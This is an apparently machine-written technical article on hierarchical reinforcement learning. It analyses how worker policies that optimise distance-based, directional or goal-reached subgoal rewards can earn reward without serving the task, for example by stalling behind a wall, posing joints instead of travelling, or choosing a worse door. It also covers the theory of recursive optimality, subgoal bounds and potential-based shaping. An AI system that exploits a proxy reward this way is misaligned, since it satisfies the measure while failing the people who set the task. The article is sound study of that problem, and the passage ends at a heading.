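# How workers satisfy distance-based and directional subgoal rewards without serving the task

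## Managers, workers and subgoal rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, say, the positions of its body and joints) and takes an action, such as a set of torques. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, these days usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of all rewards to come, each shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

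$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its face value; with $\gamma = 0.9$, for about 35%.

This works badly when rewards are rare and late. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and cross a room to a key before scoring anything. Ordinary agents rarely get that far. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is one way to address this. In its goal-conditioned form, a higher-level policy (the manager) sets an intermediate target (the subgoal), and a lower-level policy (the worker) chooses actions to reach it. The manager has far fewer decisions to learn than a single policy would. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the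 example of a drone controller that acts every 0.03 seconds. In a 30-second flight, a single policy makes 1,000 decisions, while a manager that changes course every 3 seconds makes only 10.

The manager normally learns from the task reward, which the environment gives for doing the task. The worker learns from a subgoal reward, which depends on the worker's state and the subgoal. The subgoal reward is a proxy for the task, and a worker can earn plenty of it without completing the task.

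### The loop

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIRO, a two-level system that later work still builds on. Its test agent is a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to walk through a maze, push a block out of its way, or use a block as a bridge. The loop runs like this:

1. Every $c$ steps the manager reads the current state $s_t$ and outputs a subgoal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the ant's position and in the pose of its limbs.
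2. For the next $c$ steps (the window) the worker reads the state and the subgoal and outputs actions.
3. After each action, a fixed formula compares the new state with the subgoal and gives the worker its reward.
4. At the end of the window, the manager receives the sum of the task rewards from those $c$ steps, as its reward for having chosen $g_t$.

Step 3 does not refer to the task. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use this to distinguish goal-conditioned hierarchies from the other widely used design, the options framework. In the options framework, a high-level policy picks from a set of multi-step skills. Managers in both designs learn from the task reward, but only the goal-conditioned worker gets a separate "pseudo-reward" for progress towards its subgoal.

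### Reward hiding

The separation is deliberate and dates back to at least 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divided a maze into quarters, divided those into quarters again, and put a manager in charge of each region. Each manager could order the level below it to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region.

Dayan and Hinton called their central rule reward hiding. A manager must reward its sub-managers for carrying out its orders "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". A sub-manager that misses its subgoal therefore gets nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal, while one that reaches its subgoal is rewarded even if the manager's goal is not met or the manager was wrong to set that subgoal.

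The main reason to use reward hiding is that early in training the agent has never solved the task, so the task reward carries almost no information. Under reward hiding, the lower levels can still become competent at small moves. The HIRO paper gives much the same reason for its own choice, which gives the worker a usable signal from the start, long before it could learn anything from the task reward.

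Reuse is the other attraction. The maze agent learned efficient routes between regions, including routes that its current goal did not require, so when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, it could use those routes to search for the new location. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, call this general property modularity, meaning that an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask without concern for exactly how that solution works. This is convenient, but it also means that how the subtask is solved goes unexamined.

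Hiding the task also keeps the worker's problem small. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager that knew the orders two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every level knew this much, each would face a problem as large as the whole. Another drawback they acknowledge is that each sub-manager has to learn to satisfy every order its manager might give, sensible or not. Klissarov and colleagues add that a decomposition that fits the problem poorly can slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy than it would have found without one.

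Later accounts of the maze tend to omit that the program could check exactly whether a subgoal had been met. Each subgoal was a move into a neighbouring region, and the move had either happened or not. Managers updated their own estimates only from moves that the levels below had made as ordered, so the original scheme depended on this check. A robot with continuous coordinates almost never lands precisely on its subgoal, so designers have had to replace the exact test with a formula.

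### Three families of subgoal reward

HIRO uses a distance reward:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before the action, $g_t$ is the change that the manager set, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The target is $s_t + g_t$, so the reward is minus the remaining distance to it. Suppose the ant stands at $(0,0)$ with the subgoal $(3,4)$ and steps to $(0,1)$. The remaining gap is $(3,3)$ and the reward is about $-4.24$. HIRO then rewrites the subgoal as $(3,3)$, which keeps the target in the same place until the manager picks a new one. The reward is never above zero, so the worker collects the most reward by keeping its losses small.

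The coordinates that enter this formula make up the goal space. For the ant, Nachum and colleagues used all the positional observations, without distinguishing the torso from the joints. The location of the whole robot and the bend of one leg therefore go into the same sum. With this choice, they did not have to design a goal space by hand or train the kind of learned goal representation that earlier systems needed.

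Distance rewards remain in common use in 2026. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give one to the worker in a search-and-rescue system that sets a new subgoal every $K$ steps. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, note that most attempts to shape rewards in hierarchies reward the worker with the negative distance to the subgoal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, write the standard worker reward as $-\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert_2$, where $\phi$ maps the raw state to a more compact set of features and $g_t$ is now the target itself. They object that this distance ignores which states the agent can reach from which others. They add a learned estimate of connectivity to the worker's reward and keep the distance term.

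A directional reward measures where the worker is heading. The standard example comes from Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, whose system goes by FuN:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_{\cos}\left(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right), \qquad d_{\cos}(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{|a||b|}$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is a point in a latent space, a space of learned features that the network computes from the screen image. $s_t - s_{t-i}$ is the agent's net movement over the last $i$ steps, and $g_{t-i}$ is the direction the manager issued $i$ steps ago. $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The formula averages this cosine over the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments.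 Because FuN's manager issues a direction at every step and the worker acts on the sum of the recent ones, FuN has no cleanly separated windows like HIRO's.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. They also expected the same direction to be useful in many places ("swim up for air" is one of their examples). The cosine does not depend on how far the state moves.

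FuN departs from Dayan and Hinton in another way. Its worker also receives the task reward, and learns to maximise the weighted sum

$$R_t + \alpha\, r^I_t$$

where $R_t$ stands for the task's contribution and $\alpha$ is a number that the designer picks. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a "softer approach" than full reward hiding. At $\alpha = 0$ the worker is simply an ordinary agent that learns the task; as $\alpha$ grows, the manager's directions count for more and the task for less. A misbehaving FuN worker is thus weaker evidence about the subgoal reward alone than a misbehaving HIRO worker would be, since one term of its reward does depend on the task.

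Recent papers still use both ideas. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) describes a worker that matches orders to drones or ground carriers and learns from a mix of a shared global reward and a bonus for following the manager's choice of vehicle type. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) trains a model that reasons in latent space, using the cosine in a loss that favours movement along the current subgoal.

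Goal-reached rewards come closest to the exact test in the maze. In Kulkarni and colleagues' h-DQN, a component called the internal critic checks whether the agent has achieved the current goal, such as getting the game character to the key. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reward as 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise. Each goal lasts until the agent reaches it or the episode ends.

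Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. The worker gets $-1$ for every step on which it has not reached the subgoal and 0 on the step that reaches it, so a slow arrival gives a lower total reward than a quick one. It has at most $H$ steps per subgoal, generally 20 to 30 for the two-level agents in the simulated robot tasks. Because a subgoal in HAC is a full state of the robot, the worker only has to come within some tolerance of it, and Levy and colleagues set the tolerances by hand.

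### Sorting the failures

When an episode goes badly in a manager-worker system, it can be hard to tell whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker failed to execute it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the basic difficulties of such systems. That two-way division is too coarse for studying subgoal rewards, because a worker can earn its full reward in very different situations.

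In one case, the worker collects much of the available reward without reaching the subgoal. Distance-based and directional rewards allow this because they respond to closeness or heading at every step and have no separate term for reaching the subgoal. A goal-reached reward prevents the problem only to the extent that its test matches the subgoal's purpose. The worker can still earn that reward without serving the purpose if the tolerance is too loose or the goal space omits a coordinate that matters.

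Another is harmful arrival, where the worker reaches the subgoal but damages the task on the way or by the state it ends up in. In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, Murphy (2026) describes two actions that complete the current goal for the same immediate reward, but one leaves the agent near many valuable future goals and the other leaves it trapped. If the worker's value estimate stops at completion, it may rate the two actions as equal. Murphy's fix is to add the upper level's value for whatever the agent can do next, so that the estimate favours the action that doesn't trap the agent. This is a thought experiment, but HAC does stop the estimate at completion. It sets the worker's discount factor to zero on reaching the subgoal, so nothing after that step enters the worker's return. Qian and colleagues add that users often care how an agent does a job as well as whether it finishes.

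The worker can also do exactly what the manager intended and still serve the task badly, because the subgoal itself was poor. In a toy problem from Kulkarni and colleagues, six states lie in a row. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends at state 1. The task reward is 1 if the agent has visited state 6 before finishing and 0.01 if it has not. Any state can serve as a subgoal. If the manager first chooses state 1, the worker steps left and earns its whole subgoal reward, but the episode ends with a task reward of only 0.01. The error is in the manager's choice rather than the worker's reward, and the task reward can correct it. In the experiment, the manager learned to choose states 4, 5 and 6.

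The worker's reward is at fault when the worker collects it without reaching the subgoal, or reaches the subgoal in a way that harms the task. Plain incompetence is a separate problem. In one of the Montezuma's Revenge runs, for example, the worker heads for the key, hits a skull and loses the episode without collecting any subgoal reward.

A worker can also fall short because its subgoal is unreachable. Levy and colleagues found that without a penalty for subgoals the worker had missed, HAC's upper levels always learned to set targets too far away for the level below to reach in $H$ steps. A worker with a distance reward can only get as close to such a target as those steps allow, which looks the same as stopping short of a reachable one. An experimenter therefore has to establish separately that the subgoal was within reach before attributing the failure to the worker's reward.

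## What theory guarantees about a worker that maximises its own reward

Task performance can suffer even when the worker collects as much subgoal reward as the environment allows. Theorists have worked out by how much in a few settings, most of them simpler than controlling a walking robot.

The clearest case comes from Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). In MAXQ, a programmer splits a task into subtasks, some of which call others like subroutines. Each subtask has a set of end states, and its policy receives a pseudo-reward that can depend on which one it reaches. Until then, the policy also receives the task's ordinary penalties, such as $-1$ for every move. These penalties keep a MAXQ worker closer to the task than a HIRO worker, whose reward omits them.

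### Two standards of optimality

Dietterich calls a set of policies, one per subtask, hierarchically optimal if no other set that fits the hierarchy earns more task reward. He calls it recursively optimal if each worker's policy maximises its own subtask's reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. That reward is the task reward collected during the subtask plus a pseudo-reward at the end.

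His example has two rooms side by side, connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one, with a reward of -1 for each move. A subtask called Exit ends as soon as the robot has gone through either door, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for both, and a second subtask then takes the robot to the goal. The robot is 2 moves from the goal if it leaves through the upper door and 6 moves away if it leaves through the lower one.

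One layout that fits these figures has the doors four rows apart. For a robot that starts next to the dividing wall, the counts are:

| Rows below the upper door | Moves to exit (upper / lower) | Moves to goal (upper / lower) | Door that a perfect Exit worker uses | Moves wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 11 | upper | 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 10 | upper | 0 |
| 2 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 9 | either | 0 or 4 |
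| 3 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 8 | lower | 2 |
| 4 | 5 / 1 | 7 / 7 | lower | 0 |

Three rows down, the worker correctly follows its own reward by leaving the room in 2 moves instead of 4, but the whole journey then takes 8 moves instead of 6. From the middle square, both doors are equally good by the worker's reward, but choosing the wrong one adds 4 moves to the journey. Because of ties like this, there may be more than one recursively optimal policy. Dietterich had to fix an order of preference among actions to prove that his algorithm converges to a single one.

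The manager can't correct any of this, because "exit" is the only useful order it can give in the left room. Changing the pseudo-rewards can correct it. If the upper door earns $-2$ and the lower door $-6$, the Exit worker's total reward equals minus the length of the whole journey, so the worker maximises its reward by taking the shortest journey. But $-2$ and $-6$ are the values of the two exit states under the best policy, so a programmer who knows them has already solved much of the task.

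Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the hierarchy, replaces the guesses with the resulting values, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving can take as much computation as solving the problem without a hierarchy. In Cao and Ray's *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the agent learns the pseudo-rewards and also reaches hierarchically optimal policies. Dietterich used cruder pseudo-rewards in his own experiments, with 0 for the desired end states and a fixed penalty, such as $-100$, for the rest.

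Bad pseudo-rewards can make the gap between the two standards arbitrarily large. Dietterich puts a penalty of $-L$ on the square in front of the upper door and supposes that the programmer has set a pseudo-reward of $-10L$ for leaving by the lower one. A perfect worker then crosses the penalised square every time, however large $L$ is.

A careless definition of success can do as much harm. If the robot can also move west, and the second subtask counts leaving the right room as a success alongside reaching the goal, its worker heads for whichever is nearest, which from most squares is a door. The robot ends up back in the left room, Exit sends it out again, and the loop never ends, although both workers complete every subtask they get. Dietterich met a similar problem in a larger maze, with a subtask for getting from a hallway to an intersection. Unless the subtask specified a different intersection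 from the one where the robot had started, the robot always learned to take a single step back, because the starting intersection was the easiest end state to reach.

Dietterich chose the weaker standard, recursive optimality, because it lets an algorithm learn each subtask without its context. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right room, the better door changes, so a hierarchically optimal Exit policy must depend on the goal's location. The policy with zero pseudo-rewards depends only on the robot's position, so the system can reuse it wherever the goal is, though imperfectly. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes the same trade-off. An algorithm can achieve hierarchical optimality by keeping track of every context in which a subtask might run, which matters most when the subtask has several goal states, but it must then represent much more of the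 state. In Dietterich's larger maze, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy. He also used contextual information to write a policy for that maze by hand, and judged it surely better than the best recursively optimal one.

Dietterich notes that the problem does not arise when a subtask has a single end state. This mostly doesn't cover goal-conditioned systems, even though each subgoal is a single point. HAC accepts any state within a tolerance of the subgoal. If the goal space leaves out velocity, or the position of a block, many different states count as reaching the same subgoal. If a subgoal lasts a fixed number of steps, the worker can be anywhere when they run out. A single end state also helps in MAXQ only because the worker still receives the task's negative rewards on the way there. A HIRO worker would lose no subgoal reward by crossing the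 penalty square.

### How much reward a choice of subgoals can cost

HIRO's manager has an advantage over the manager in the two-room example because it can set a subgoal at the upper door. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much task reward such a manager can lose through the choice of goal space.

Let $f$ map each state to a point in the goal space. When the manager picks a subgoal $g$ in state $s_t$, the worker responds with some way of behaving for the next $c$ steps, written $\Psi(s_t, g)$. For a perfect worker with a distance reward, this is

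$$\Psi(s_t,g)=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{c}\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-D(f(s_{t+k}),g)\big]$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\pi$ ranges over all $c$-step behaviours. Nachum and colleagues treat the subgoal as a label for the behaviour that it sets off. They compare the best manager that has to work through subgoals with the best manager that could pick any $c$-step behaviour directly:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi)=\sup_{s}\left[V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)\right]$$

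$V$ is the expected task return from state $s$. $\pi^*$ is the unrestricted manager's policy, and $\pi^*_{\text{hier}}$ is the policy of the manager that sets subgoals. The supremum is the largest difference over all starting states.

Now suppose that for every state and every $c$-step behaviour, some subgoal makes the worker do nearly the same thing. "Nearly" means that the probabilities of where the agent will be after $1, 2, \dots, c$ steps differ by at most $\epsilon$ on a weighted average. The difference at each step is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The last step of the window gets extra weight, because everything afterwards depends on where the window ends. With the constant simplified, the theorem is then

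$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\;\epsilon$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute task reward in any state. The proof takes the best unrestricted manager, swaps each behaviour it picks for the matching subgoal, and works out how far the agent's visits to each state can drift as a result. The best manager that sets subgoals does at least as well as this imitation.

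The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 10$ and task rewards between $-1$ and 1, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 2,070. Returns lie between $-100$ and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.097. Guaranteeing a loss under 10 requires $\epsilon$ below 0.005. A goal space can fail this condition and still work for a particular task, since most tasks need only a few of the possible behaviours.

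The theorem does not require the worker to reach its subgoals. If a worker always stops halfway but the manager can set every subgoal twice as far away, the manager can still get the same behaviours, so performance does not drop. Performance is lost when no subgoal produces some useful behaviour. For example, every subgoal that gets the ant to the right spot might also make it fall over, so the manager cannot get it there upright.

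The guarantee covers only the best possible manager, which training may not find. Nachum and colleagues also assume that the task reward depends only on states. That reward can penalise passing through a bad state, even in the middle of a window, but not drawbacks of the actions themselves, such as energy use.

Imperfect workers are a harder problem. In principle $\Psi$ could describe a clumsy worker, and $\epsilon$ would then include the clumsiness, but measuring $\epsilon$ would mean checking every state and every behaviour. Nachum and colleagues therefore prove a second result that leads to a training objective, and this one assumes a worker that exactly maximises a modified reward:

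$$\log\rho(s')-\log P_\pi(s')-D(f(s'),g)$$

Here $s'$ is the state the worker is in at a given step of the window, $\rho$ is a fixed reference distribution over states and $P_\pi(s')$ is the probability that the worker's behaviour leads to $s'$ at that step. Because of the two logarithms, which a plain distance reward lacks, the worker does best by matching a distribution of states centred on $g$, not by getting as close as possible to $g$. The same bound holds if the goal space also predicts the agent's movements to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\epsilon^2/8$.

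This second guarantee therefore does not apply to HIRO. Even Nachum and colleagues could only approximate the added terms with neural networks, and they trained on an average over stored experience, although the theorem requires the worst case. Still, theirs was the only learned goal space that performed nearly as well as hand-picked position coordinates on the ant tasks.

### Potential-based shaping

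A designer may also want to give the worker extra guidance without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established when this is safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The set of optimal policies stays the same, whatever the original reward and however the environment behaves. The converse also holds: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that knowing some moves to be impossible does not widen the designer's options, provided that the agent might be able to choose between the moves that remain.

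The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over $T$ steps the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If the agent continues forever, with $\gamma < 1$ and a bounded potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a standard algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the initial estimates.

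An obvious potential for a worker is minus the distance to its subgoal. With $\gamma = 1$, $F$ is then how much closer the worker gets at each step, and the worker loses that reward if it retreats. A plain distance reward instead rewards the worker at every step for its current position.

Two routes along a line show how the plain distance reward differs from the shaping term. Both start 2 units from the subgoal and reach it in four steps. On the first, the worker moves one unit closer, waits for two steps and then arrives, so its distances after each step are 1, 1, 1, 0. On the second, it starts by stepping away, so its distances are 3, 2, 1, 0. Without discounting, the plain distance reward totals $-3$ for the first route and $-6$ for the second, while the shaping term totals 2 for both. Jenner and colleagues prove that any shaping term must give equal totals to routes with the same start,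 end and length. The plain distance reward does not, so adding it to a goal-reached reward can change which route is best.

A designer also cannot replace the distance reward with $F$ alone, because in the endless setting every policy would then earn $-\Phi(s_0)$ and the worker would have nothing to learn. $F$ has to be added to a base reward, and the theorem preserves the optimal policies for that base reward. A worker's base reward is normally for reaching the subgoal, so if the quickest way there ruins the task, it remains the best policy after shaping. FuN's worker has the task reward in its sum, but the cosine added to it is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem does not cover that sum.

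*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out a problem that also affects windows: when an episode stops after $N$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on the agent's choices. In the paper's example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first, but shaping makes the second optimal for any $\gamma$ above $10/99$. Setting the potential to zero wherever the episode stops fixes this.

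If training treats each window as an episode, setting the final potential to zero can remove the worker's incentive to approach a subgoal it can't reach within the window. Suppose the subgoal is 15 steps away, the window is 10 steps long and the base reward is $-1$ per step until arrival. Every route then earns a base reward of $-10$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the distance potential kept at the end, walking straight towards the subgoal earns an extra 10 and standing still earns nothing extra. With the final potential at zero, every route earns an extra 15, so the worker has no reason to move. This happens because the correction preserves the base reward's preferences between routes, and the base reward gives no credit for partial progress.

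Gao and Toni (2015), in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added reward shaping to MAXQ and proved that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. In their experiments, it could converge even with misleading potentials. Convergence does not guarantee that the learned policies serve the task, because a recursively optimal system can still leave a room by a door that is worse for the overall task.

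### What the results guarantee together

Suppose a worker's reward combines the task's penalties along the way with the value of the end state to the manager. Any extra guidance is a difference in potential, with the potential set to zero at the end of the window. If the worker maximises this reward and the manager makes the best use of the worker, the system does as well on the task as its hierarchy allows. If the subgoals can also produce nearly every behaviour, then by Nachum and colleagues' first theorem the system performs nearly as well as the best possible policy.

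The reward for HIRO's worker meets none of the theorems' conditions. It includes no penalties from the task, it distinguishes end states only by their distance from the subgoal, and it is not a potential difference. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing useful about the worker's performance on the task, though they don't prove that it will do badly. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (2022) assumes that the best policies for the parts combine into the best policy for the whole. It calls this assumption "restrictive, but not unreasonable" and gives two cases where it makes sense: a subtask that leaves no choices open, and a finished subtask that has no influence on later ones. An ant that crosses an empty floor roughly fits the second case, but one that shoves a block on the way does not, because the block stays where the ant left it and can affect later subtasks.

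Learned rewards also weaken the guarantees. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas current systems often keep revising their guidance during training.

An agent can also lose reward by switching subtasks too late, even when every subtask has a good policy. In an example from *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a random event makes a different subtask the best choice, and the agent loses reward because it can't promptly stop the current one. The same can happen in HIRO, where the worker pursues a subgoal until the window ends, even if a change just after the manager chose it has made it outdated.

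## Calculated cases: distance and goal-reached rewards

The theorems do not determine how a HIRO-style worker will behave, but simple arithmetic can show which behaviour its reward favours in a given situation. The illustrative cases below use invented distances and penalties, except where the values come from a named system. They show what a perfect maximiser of the formula would do, and a trained worker may behave differently.

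### Stalling behind a wall

A worker with a distance reward stands 1 unit from its subgoal, with a wall in between. If it stays still, it receives $-1$ on every step. The path around the wall takes eight steps and passes through distances of 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, after which the worker receives no further penalty.

Over a ten-step window without discounting, staying in place gives a total reward of $-10$ and the detour gives $-19$. The worker therefore gets more reward by never reaching a subgoal it could have reached with two steps left. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward penalizes a detour away from the subgoal even when the detour is the only way to reach it.

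The detour costs 19 once, while the cost of staying keeps growing, so the detour wins if the worker counts more than 19 steps. For a worker that looks ahead forever, the answer depends on the discount factor. Staying is worth $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the detour is worth

$$-(2+3\gamma+4\gamma^2+4\gamma^3+3\gamma^4+2\gamma^5+\gamma^6)$$

The table adds a slightly longer detour, with distances of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives the share of the worker's total weighting that falls on steps after the tenth.

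| Discount factor | Staying | 8-step detour | 10-step detour | Weight after step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | −14.5 | −20.2 | 35% |
| 0.95 | −20 | −16.6 | −24.2 | 60% |
| 0.99 | −100 | −18.5 | −28.0 | 90% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the worker stalls in both cases. At 0.95 it takes the shorter detour but not the longer one, and at 0.99 it takes either. The worker switches from stalling to taking the eight-step detour at about 0.938.

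Which row applies to a real system depends on its discount factor and on how its training treats the end of a window. HIRO's worker has a discount factor of 0.99. Nachum and colleagues update its value estimate by adding the current step's reward to the discounted value of the next state, with the target unchanged, even on the last step of a window. The worker therefore learns the value of pursuing the current subgoal indefinitely, although the manager replaces it after ten steps in the HIRO baseline of *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019). Because it learns this long-run value, a perfect HIRO worker would go round this wall.

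The worker in Director, a system that learns from camera images, also takes distant rewards into account. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, train it on imagined sequences of states, which they cut into eight-step pieces, each one window long. A learned value estimate fills in the rewards after the cut, assuming that the goal stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 92% of the weight falls after the window. Director's worker is rewarded for similarity to its goal, so the totals in the table don't apply to it, but it can also learn to take a detour whose benefit comes late.

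HRAC, the system in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), comes closer to the problem. In its continuous tasks, it gives the worker a distance reward, a ten-step window and a discount factor of 0.95. If the worker's value estimate extends past the window, as HIRO's does, the worker would take the eight-step detour but not the ten-step one.

HRAC also has a partial defence, because it penalises the manager for choosing subgoals that the worker cannot reach within a window of steps. Two places on opposite sides of a wall can therefore count as far apart even if they are close in space. The penalty would discourage a subgoal that takes 12 steps to reach. But both detours in the table fit into ten steps, so the manager would receive no penalty for the subgoal at which the worker stalls.

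Looking far ahead also has a drawback. If the detour takes 20 steps, a HIRO worker may start it and be further from the subgoal at the end of the window than at the beginning. Finishing the detour then depends on the manager picking the same target again.

A worker may also fail to discover a detour that would earn it more reward. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Keeping Your Distance*, using a reward that depends only on where an episode ends. The agent earns 1 if it ends within a threshold of the goal, and minus its distance from the goal otherwise. In the wall example, staying put earns $-1$. A worker that follows the detour and stops after one step earns $-2$, and stopping after each later step earns $-3$, $-4$, $-4$, $-3$, $-2$, $-1$ and finally 1. Completing the detour is the best policy, but stopping at any of the seven earlier steps earns no more than staying put,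 and at six of them it earns less.

Most reinforcement learning improves a policy through small changes, keeping those that raise the reward. For a worker that is standing still, the first changes towards the detour all lower the reward. Trott and colleagues call such a policy a stable local optimum when training pulls every nearby policy back to it. Their example is an agent on a bent circular track, where one stretch passes close to the goal without leading directly to it. Training on the distance reward leaves the agent on that stretch. So a long horizon makes the detour worth taking, but the worker still has to find the whole detour by chance during exploration.

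### Posing instead of travelling

When a goal space mixes several kinds of coordinates, a worker can get close to its subgoal by matching the easy ones. Suppose a subgoal asks an ant robot to travel 1 metre and to change five joint angles by 0.5 radians each. The initial distance is

$$\sqrt{1^2+5\times 0.5^2}=\sqrt{2.25}=1.5$$

If the ant adjusts its joints and stays where it is, the remaining distance is 1.0. If it travels the full metre but leaves its joints wrong, the remaining distance is $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. By this formula, the ant that stays where it is ends up closer to its subgoal, even though the task probably needed it to travel the metre.

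The two options tie with four joints, and each additional joint makes travel count for less. The units also matter, because the formula adds squared metres to squared radians. If the designer had measured travel in centimetres, it would have far outweighed the joints.

A perfect worker would both walk and pose, and end at a distance of zero. But posing is faster than walking. Suppose the ant can adjust its joints in one step but walks only 0.1 metres per step, and its joints stay out of place by the full 0.5 while it walks. Over a ten-step window, the rewards total $-10$ for posing straight away and about $-12.3$ for walking. If the subgoal never ends and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted rewards total $-100$ for posing forever and about $-12$ for walking first and then posing.

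A long-sighted worker should therefore walk. But it may learn to pose first, because bending a few joints takes much less coordination than walking. After that, every attempted stride disturbs a pose that already earns reward, which leaves the worker in the kind of trap that Trott and colleagues describe.

In HIRO's goal space, the ranges of the coordinates partly protect against this. The manager can set a shift of up to 10 units in each horizontal direction, but only 0.5 in height, 1 in each of four orientation coordinates, and 0.5 or 0.3 in each of eight joint angles. If it sets the maximum shift in all fifteen coordinates, the worker starts at a distance of about 14.3 from the goal. The distance is still 14.1 if the worker matches everything except the horizontal position, but drops to 2.4 if it matches only the horizontal position.

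*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) describes these ranges as an implicit prior, a built-in bias towards moving the body. Dividing each coordinate by its range removes the bias, because every coordinate then contributes equally. For the same maximal subgoal, the initial distance becomes $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Matching only the horizontal position leaves a distance of 3.6, while matching everything else leaves 1.4. This rescaling looks like routine preprocessing, but it reverses which part of the subgoal yields more reward.

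The protection depends on the manager setting distant subgoals. In the one-metre example, the worker still earns more by posing its joints than by travelling, however far away subgoals are allowed to be. If the manager set the subgoal 3 metres away, posing would leave a distance of 3.0 and travelling would leave 1.12. A manager that detects its worker standing still could therefore get it to walk by setting subgoals farther away than it needs the worker to go.

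Designers can also drop the joints from the goal space. HRAC and the 2019 study by Nachum, Tang and colleagues use only horizontal positions as subgoals. The worker then earns nothing by posing, but its reward is also the same whether or not the ant arrives on its feet.

### Stopping just short

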